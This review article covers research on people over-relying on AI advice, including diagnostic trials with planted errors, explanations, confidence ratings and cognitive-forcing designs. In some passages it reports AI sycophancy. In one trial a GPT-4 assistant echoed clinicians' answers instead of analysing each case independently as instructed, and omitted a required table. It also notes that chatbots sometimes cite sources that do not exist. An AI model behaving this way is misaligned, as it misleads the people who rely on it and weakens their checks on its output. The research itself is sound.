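Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. That doesn't quite follow, because whether following advice is sensible depends on what a person could know at the time. Nobody had told the participants that the AI was bad at film trivia, and most people would expect a computer to be better at it than they are. The stronger evidence for the conclusion is that people with AI got fewer questions right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

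These experiments also tested pay on its own, whereas Shaw and Nave had combined it with feedback. In three of them, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining to answer. Among people with AI, these payments raised accuracy by five to seven percentage points, to between 14% and 17%. People who could choose whether to ask for advice also asked less often when they were paid this way. Pay alone therefore helps a little, but people with AI still rarely declined to answer.

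### Doctors and planted errors

Doctors have more knowledge for checking an AI's answers, and more reason to check them. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

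Physicians who got the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on them.

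The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to below what it was without AI. Qazi and colleagues also didn't include untrained physicians, so the training may have helped, but it didn't fully protect people from flawed advice.

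Experience doesn't fully protect people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

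Studies that plant errors in an AI's answers can show how people respond to mistakes, but not how often people encounter them in practice. Qazi's trial planted errors in half of the cases, far more than a doctor would expect from a good current model. If people follow 80% of an AI's wrong answers, they will accept 400 errors in 1,000 questions from an AI that is wrong half of the time, and 16 from one that is wrong 2% of the time. Even if the better AI made them stop checking, they would accept only 20.

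But each remaining error may be harder to catch. People who almost never see a mistake have little reason to look for one, and a strong model is likely to fail on questions that are hard for people too. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models often answered most of them correctly, but all failed on the most obscure one. Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to notice than the ones these models make on their own.

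Studies of ordinary practice are less alarming. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which clinicians accepted a false automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. These were real machine errors, and they led to unnecessary drugs for some patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's assessment. A classification program could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that doctors were not simply copying the AI, though it doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

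### What makes a wrong answer easy to accept

An AI's most obvious attraction is that it saves effort. Nave said in the interview that a chatbot is available day and night and never gets tired, which makes it easier to consult than any human expert. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to check. Saved effort would also explain why pay helps. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people with AI also become more confident, and merely avoiding work would give them no reason to feel surer of the result.

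Fluency may account for some of that confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review by Koch (2026), reports that in an experiment with 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. NEJM Clinician calls the danger to physicians a "fluency trap", though Qazi's trial did not compare fluent advice with clumsy advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent language plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

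People also seem to adopt the AI's confidence. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced it but did not remove it. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender"*, Dolan (2026) reports that Shaw suspects sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also contributes.

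The best-known study of people's confidence when using AI supports a narrower conclusion than its publicity suggests. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024; published in Computers in Human Behavior in 2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, 246 people used ChatGPT for every problem. On average, they solved 13.0 but thought they had solved 16.5. Most said they relied heavily on the AI, often by copying in the question and accepting the reply.

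The second experiment included a group without AI and used data from 452 of the 500 people recruited. People with ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems and thought they had solved 17.1. People without it solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four problems, so ChatGPT raised scores and people's estimates of them by about the same amount. In both groups, people's confidence in an answer was a similarly poor guide to whether it was right.

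At least part of people's mistake was overestimating the AI. After the first experiment, participants guessed that ChatGPT would solve 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it actually solved 13.7. Someone who believes that will reasonably follow its advice and expect a high score. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their own scores slightly more.

There is less evidence on whether people check answers less because they feel the AI shares responsibility for the result. Shaw and Nave include handing over responsibility in their definition of surrender, but leave testing the effect of personal accountability to future experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work from 2000 in which people who were held accountable for accuracy relied less on automated aids. This suggests that responsibility matters, but it doesn't show that people feel less responsible when they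 use a chatbot.

### Ignoring right answers

People in these experiments also lost many points by not using good advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they got 29% of the puzzles wrong even when the chatbot was set to give correct answers, mostly because they never opened it. This has the same result as under-reliance, though it is not strictly the same thing.

As AI improves, failing to use its right answers comes to cause more errors than accepting its wrong ones. Suppose people used a chatbot that was right 95% of the time in the same way the participants used theirs. Out of 1,000 puzzles, they would get about 276 wrong where the chatbot had the right answer, and only about 34 wrong where it didn't. People would probably use such a chatbot more if they knew how good it was, so the real imbalance would be smaller.

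Researchers have also long found that people are reluctant to take advice. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's opinion, even though moving further would make them more accurate. The same can happen with AI. In a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which Koch reviews, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted.

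Overconfidence can therefore lead to either mistake, depending on whether people trust the AI or themselves too much. A general warning to be sceptical would help the first group and harm the second. Qazi's group has since tested warning signals with 72 physicians, aiming to get them to check less accurate recommendations more closely (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

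## Do explanations, sources and confidence ratings help people spot errors?

If an AI explained its reasons, people might be better able to tell good advice from bad. For example, a doctor who is unsure about an AI's diagnosis might notice that it relies on a symptom the patient doesn't have. This hope motivated much of the early research on explainable AI, but the results were disappointing.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions. Each condition had about 100 people. On the beer reviews, people working alone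 were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people agree with it more whether it was right or wrong, so they became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is not very surprising for the test questions, because one of the researchers wrote the explanations and argued for the wrong options in the same concise tone as for the right ones. Someone who couldn't solve the question had little basis for telling a good argument from a bad one.

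### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that earlier experiments had used the wrong kind of task. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as answering the question, people may as well follow the AI or ignore it. Explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the task.

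Five studies with 731 people tested this using mazes. Participants had to find which of four possible exits was the real one. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path through the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which had 50 rows and 50 columns. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right, up") did not help in mazes of any size.

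An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the AI is wrong on a fifth of the mazes, and a person would spend up to three minutes to avoid a wrong answer. Following the AI without checking is then as bad, on average, as losing 0.2 × 180 = 36 seconds. Checking takes the time needed for the check itself, plus the time to solve the maze in the fifth of cases where the check finds an error.

| Expected cost in seconds | Follow the AI blindly | Solve the maze alone | Check a highlighted path | Check written directions |
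|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 36 | 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Large maze | 36 | 100 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 60 + 20 = 80 |

In the small maze, the person can easily find the exit with or without help. In the large one, following the AI takes less effort than solving the maze, so someone without an explanation will accept its errors. An explanation that highlights the path makes checking the AI's answer the easiest option, but written directions don't.

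Two other results fit this account. Over-reliance fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for a right answer from one cent to 50 cents. It also fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw this version. But every wrong answer in these studies came with a visible error. A chatbot may support a wrong answer with an argument that has no obvious flaw, so even a careful reader can miss the mistake.

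### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. An explanation that shows the path through a maze does this well, because tracing a path is much easier than finding one. A cited passage can also help. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and quotes a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia confirming it, they can verify the answer without searching elsewhere.

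A passage can also be genuine without showing that the AI's answer is right. Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. The reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader still has to read the whole review to check the classification. Even a path through a maze would not be enough if the question were which of three exits is closest, because a path to one exit does not show that the other two are further away.

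Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from published studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people using the AI did better than people alone and better than the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but five cases are few, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public.

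If that is right, better explanations will not help at all with questions whose answers nobody can check yet, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan next year. Explanations can also mislead people when the AI reaches the right answer for a bad reason, because someone who notices the bad reason may reject the answer.

### Sources that people open

A source only lets people verify an answer if they read it, and often they don't. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies people followed an AI's links only 10% to 28% of the time, and about 7% in one case involving health questions.

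Warren's group made the sources much easier to reach. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two pieces of evidence on the same screen before choosing whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

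Most participants (64%) opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed these rates. Explanations partly replaced reading the evidence, since 83% of participants without an explanation opened all of it, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

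Everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence, so there is no comparison group for the 36% and we can't tell whether the evidence helped people reject wrong verdicts. Participants could also choose "more research" without having to do any. The experiment does show that people will read sources if they are short and easy to reach, which fits the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort.

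Listing sources may affect people even if they don't read them. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which over-reliance was lower when a language model listed its sources, although participants clicked on them only 22% to 28% of the time. Kim and colleagues had made sure the sources were accurate. Real chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support the answer, and a reader who never clicks won't find out. Readers may also judge a source badly. In Warren's experiment, which left out the names of the sources, some people found passages more credible because they contained statistics.

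### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Radiologists can check an AI's reasoning against the scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. Some worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, assigned at random: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

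| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often they followed a right diagnosis | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

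The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also right. For the list, these columns refer to the top diagnosis.

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw step-by-step reasoning as when they saw hardly any explanation (last column). This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were somewhat more likely to follow correct diagnoses. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right on one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step. This could account for a good part of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups.

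The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice's quality. On cases where GPT-4's advice was equally accurate in every format, radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning scored 94% and those shown little or no explanation scored 90%, a difference that was not significant. Radiologists shown the reasoning still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The reasoning may therefore help, but the trial doesn't show that it does so by helping radiologists catch errors.

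The list did badly because radiologists usually stayed with GPT-4's top diagnosis when it was wrong. A list might be expected to keep doctors from settling on one diagnosis too soon, since they are taught to consider several. The top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right one was second on the list.

### Reasoning traces and people's confidence

Many newer AI models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some chatbots show users the trace or a summary of it. The trace does not always match how the model reached its answer, even though it can look like a record of that process.

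Fernandes's earlier experiments found that people with ChatGPT overestimated their scores. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning traces help people judge their own accuracy. They gave 559 people ten logical reasoning problems and an AI that solved only five of them. Participants had to consult the AI on every problem. They saw either its answer alone, its answer with a summary of its reasoning, or a full trace with the answer hidden behind a button.

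| | Problems solved | Problems people thought they had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 6.2 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Answer and summary | 6.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Full trace | 5.5 | 7.9 | 2.4 |

The full traces seem to have done harm, but they came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The researchers chose problems on which both models scored the same, but participants could ask follow-up questions, which the smaller model may have answered less well. The comparison between the two GPT-5 groups is fairer. In that comparison, the summaries made people trust the AI slightly more but did not improve their scores or their estimates of those scores.

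The experiment also measured people's confidence in each answer. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, for example if about 80% of the answers people give with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In all three groups, people were only five to seven points more confident on a 100-point scale when they were right than when they were wrong.

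The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of

(confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 90% confident scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Participants averaged 0.29 with answers alone, 0.30 with summaries and 0.34 with full traces, so they would have done better on this measure by moving the slider to the middle every time.

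Some people used the AI's reasoning as a check. Of those with full traces, 21% described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the AI's, while 35% described mostly accepting the AI's answers. Among those with summaries, the figures were 29% and 28%.

### What a confidence rating has to do

When checking takes a lot of time or effort, people need to know which answers are most worth checking. Confidence ratings could help them choose, but only if wrong answers tend to get lower ratings than right ones. An AI that is right on 70% of questions and rates its confidence in every answer at 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the errors.

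A chatbot's wording is often a poor substitute for a confidence rating. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but the reader normally sees only the text. The model might give one answer a probability of 55% and another 95%, and state both equally firmly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in the answers of three language models with the models' own confidence. The models' confidence was generally closer to the share of answers that were right, and it was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

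Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence. The researchers showed this by selecting suitable explanations from an experiment they had already run, so they did not test a chatbot that adjusts its own wording. Such a chatbot would still mislead people whenever the model was confident and wrong.

People respond to confidence ratings even when the ratings are useless. In Warren's fact-checking experiment, the researchers picked claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants still used 63% of its high-certainty verdicts and 47% of its low-certainty ones. This was a reasonable mistake, since they couldn't have known that the ratings were uninformative, but it means that a bad rating can do harm.

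### A traffic light for doctors

Qazi's group tested warning signals on 72 physicians, all trained in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown as a traffic light.

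According to the trial's registered plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would rate their confidence in each recommendation. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the advice. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be quite small or quite large. The gain is about half of the 14 points by which planted errors lowered physicians' scores in the group's earlier trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Physicians saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so it isn't clear which helped.

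Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which made warnings unusually informative. Suppose a light turns red for 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the results would be:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Red lights on wrong answers | Red lights on right answers | Chance that a red light means an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
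| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

With a very accurate AI, most warnings would be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them. The warning light could still save work. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a doctor who checked only the 140 marked red would look at 45 of the 50 errors.

A more serious problem is that the models may miss the same errors. Suppose each of three models misses one wrong answer in five. All three will miss 0.8% of wrong answers (0.2³) if they fail independently, but 20% if they always fail on the same ones. When all three miss an error, the doctor sees a reassuring light next to a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than seeing no light.

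The trial could not measure this risk, because the researchers had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use it would rate its own, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could also lead it to rate that diagnosis highly. The other two models come from different companies but probably learned from much of the same text. Averaging the ratings can also hide disagreement among the three models. If ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests were 80%, ratings of 95%, 95% and 55% would average about 82% and produce an orange light despite the one low rating.

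A stricter trial would use mistakes that the models actually make and count how often the light fails to turn red for them. Until someone runs one, doctors have good reason to check important diagnoses against something other than another language model, such as a blood test or the relevant passage in a treatment guideline.

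## Does it help to make people think before they accept an answer?

People who work out their own answer before seeing an AI's can check one against the other. Many don't work out an answer first, so some designers build that step in. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think at a set point. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often misdiagnose because they put the evidence together badly, even though they have the knowledge they need. Checklists, a pause before the diagnosis, and a rule that the doctor must first exclude an alternative are meant to prevent this.

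### Three ways to interrupt people

Much of the later work on AI starts from an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it missed that ingredient and might suggest replacing the broccoli on a plate that also held rice.

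Some participants worked without AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away, in some cases with a confidence score. The rest saw the same suggestion and explanation in one of three ways:

- **Answer first.** People made their own choice, then saw the AI's and could change their minds.
- **Wait.** A message told people for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- **Ask.** People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

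| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

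Cognitive forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The table gives a rough estimate of how people did on the three-quarters of meals where the AI was right. They picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once and 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. People seem to have made less use of good suggestions as well as bad ones, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

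The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. A 30-second delay may work about as well as asking people to commit to an answer, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the simpler ones. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences were not significant. People who trusted and liked their version less tended to do better when the AI was wrong, and this correlation is the main evidence for the trade-off. People who are sceptical of AI might produce the same correlation under any design, because they trust it less and check it more.

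Some people enjoy effortful thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Among the half of participants who scored higher on it, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. Forcing helped the two halves much more equally at picking the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. Only the higher-scoring half trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

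### Questioning an AI's plan

Many AI tools now draw up a plan before they produce a long piece of work. The user must then judge whether the approach is sensible, which is harder than recognising food on a plate. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on such plans with 214 people. The tasks included analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft by GPT-4o and rated how ready the plan and draft were for use.

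One group then picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans, and used the feedback to judge who had noticed.

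People who questioned assumptions over-relied least, and people who answered what-if questions over-relied most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompts. Combining the prompts brought no further improvement, although participants rated the combination most helpful. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questioning assumptions was the most effective way to reduce over-reliance, but their results support only the narrower claim that it works better than asking what-if questions.

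A statistical model in an appendix to the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes even this less certain. Its accuracy estimates are 33% for the group that questioned assumptions, 42% for both prompts, 52% for no prompts and 58% for what-if questions, the reverse of the order in the main results. In the model, people also do better on plans with errors, while in the main results they do worse. An accidental swap of right and wrong judgements in the model would explain both reversals, but the paper does not address the contradiction.

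Interviews with 12 other people suggest why questioning assumptions might help. The prompts made participants go back to parts of the plan they had skipped. One person realised that the AI had assumed it had information missing from the task. What-if questions also made people think, but several found them tiring, and one said the questions interrupted their train of thought.

Drosos, Sarkar and Toronto (2025) studied "provocations", short texts that criticise an AI's suggestion or propose alternatives. According to the paper's title, provocations "help restore critical thinking" to work done with AI, and Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) cite the study as an example of how to counter over-reliance. But more critical thinking does not guarantee better decisions. Ghosh's participants found the combined prompts most helpful but did not become measurably better at noticing errors.

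### Who should answer first?

Ghosh's prompts came after the AI's work. Another approach is to withhold the AI until people have started the task themselves. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) found in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* that whether this helps depends on how much time people have.

The 393 participants played city councillors. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read up to seven documents, some more trustworthy than others, and wrote an essay defending their decision on the offer. Essays gained a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source could be trusted, and lost points for mistakes such as invented facts. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o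 for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

When people had 10 minutes to write an essay, those who had the chatbot from the start did better. The average score was 3.80 for people who had it for the first third of the time, 3.49 for those who had it throughout and 2.75 for those without it. With 30 minutes, people who began alone tended to do better. People who had only 10 minutes did not have enough time to work alone.

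Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start later recalled less of the documents than those who never had it. People who got it only for the last third of the time wrote less one-sided essays than people without it, and made a similar number of arguments. So when there is enough time, thinking first and consulting the AI later looks like a good approach, at least for this kind of task.

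*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues, complicates this advice. It used the same cases and scoring as Goh's earlier trial, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored little better than physicians without it. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a clinician and tested it with 70 American physicians, randomly assigning groups of them to one of two orders.

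In the AI-first group, clinicians pasted the case into the AI and read its analysis before writing their own answers. In the other group, clinicians first answered using conventional resources such as medical reference sites. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its analysis, and kept or revised what they had written.

The AI could also combine the two views in a table that listed the possible diagnoses, who had suggested each one (the clinician, the AI or both), and the findings for and against it. Clinicians could then discuss the case with the AI. The AI was supposed to show the table automatically to clinicians who had answered first, but it left the table out in 10% of their cases. The table was optional for the AI-first group.

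Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI answered first. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better (1.1% to 16%). This result is evidence against a rule that people should always think first, but it was a secondary outcome and needs confirming.

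One likely reason is that the AI was more accurate than most clinicians on these cases. Its score when working alone was 87% in the paper's results section and 90% in the abstract. Being swayed by advice usually helps if the advice is usually right. The trial included no planted errors in the AI's advice, so it can't show which order protects people better when the AI is wrong.

The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI. It was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three diagnoses from a clinician working on the same case 48% of the time when it had received that clinician's answers, but only 3% of the time when it had not.

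Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy. Whatever the cause, a second opinion that echoes the first is less likely to include a diagnosis the clinician has missed, and its agreement may be falsely reassuring. The AI could instead finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's answers, so that clinicians could still think first without influencing its advice.

The comparison with conventional resources is less reliable than the comparison between the two orders. The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% is the average for the first answers of the clinicians who later consulted it. Some of their improvement to 82% could have come from looking at the case again. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

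### Evidence without a recommendation

In all of these designs, the AI eventually gives an answer, or may give one. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues that it often shouldn't. Miller compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, then gives you evidence for and against it and any other option you raise. Miller sees cognitive forcing as Bluster's approach with the advice delayed.

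Miller proposes an alternative called evaluative AI. In one example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The program highlights three likely ones without choosing between them, and the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The program then lists the evidence in favour, such as the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding, and the evidence against, such as its asymmetric shape and itchiness. The doctor can check the other conditions in the same way.

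This resembles how good diagnosticians work. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one explanation did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. An AI that argues only for its own answer gives people little help in finding such evidence.

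A program needs some way to decide what counts as evidence for an option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called the weight of evidence. In its standard form it is

log (probability of the sign if the condition is present ÷ probability of the sign if it is absent)

Suppose 30% of lesions of one type bleed, compared with 10% of other lesions. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1, so bleeding is evidence for that type. If 10% of lesions of that type itch, compared with 20% of others, the ratio is 0.5 and the logarithm is about −0.7, so itching is evidence against it. If the two signs are independent, their weights (the logarithms) can be added, which gives 0.4 in favour. A user who sees the weights could therefore add them up to work out which option the program favours.

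In Le's experiments, people who received evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation. They relied less on the AI's errors, but also rejected slightly more good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in a later experiment. Participants saw evidence only if they requested it, and made limited use of it. Miller had anticipated that people who ignore an AI's explanations might ignore its evidence too. Miller also expected evaluative AI to take more mental effort, and recommended it mainly for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider.

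Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose a more confrontational approach in which AI systems disagree in front of the user. Some would act as devil's advocates, so that people have to weigh conflicting arguments before they decide. They argue that the systems must be genuinely different, because near-identical models would produce only a sham debate. They also recognise that disagreement might confuse people, and suggest measuring eye movements, pupil size and brain activity to tell confusion from careful thought.

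This proposal still needs testing. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a devil's advocate that always opposes it will attack a right answer 19 times out of 20. The user then has to recognise that the objection is weak. Participants in Bansal's experiment could not reliably do this with arguments about law school test questions, so a fluent devil's advocate might talk people out of good answers.

### When is the interruption worth it?

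Making people think takes time. Buçinca's waiting design added half a minute to each decision about a meal. In Everett's trial, answering before the AI took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six clinicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. An extra minute and a half is reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, but few people would accept it for every question they ask a chatbot.

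Rejected good advice may be a larger cost, and it grows as AI improves. In Buçinca's experiment, cognitive forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by an estimated five points when the AI was right. If those two effects stayed the same for an AI that is right on a share *a* of questions, the overall effect in percentage points would be

19(1 − *a*) − 5*a* = 19 − 24*a*

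The net effect of cognitive forcing on accuracy is zero when the AI is right about 79% of the time. Cognitive forcing would add about five points with an AI that is right 60% of the time, but subtract about four with one that is right 95% of the time. These numbers are rough, because the five-point loss in cases where the AI is right is uncertain and people might behave differently with a better AI. They are also based on the assumption that all mistakes are equally harmful.

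The calculation covers only answers that people give with the AI's help. A small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting if thinking first kept people able to manage without the AI. These experiments offer little evidence on whether it does, apart from Zhi's test of what people remembered from the documents.

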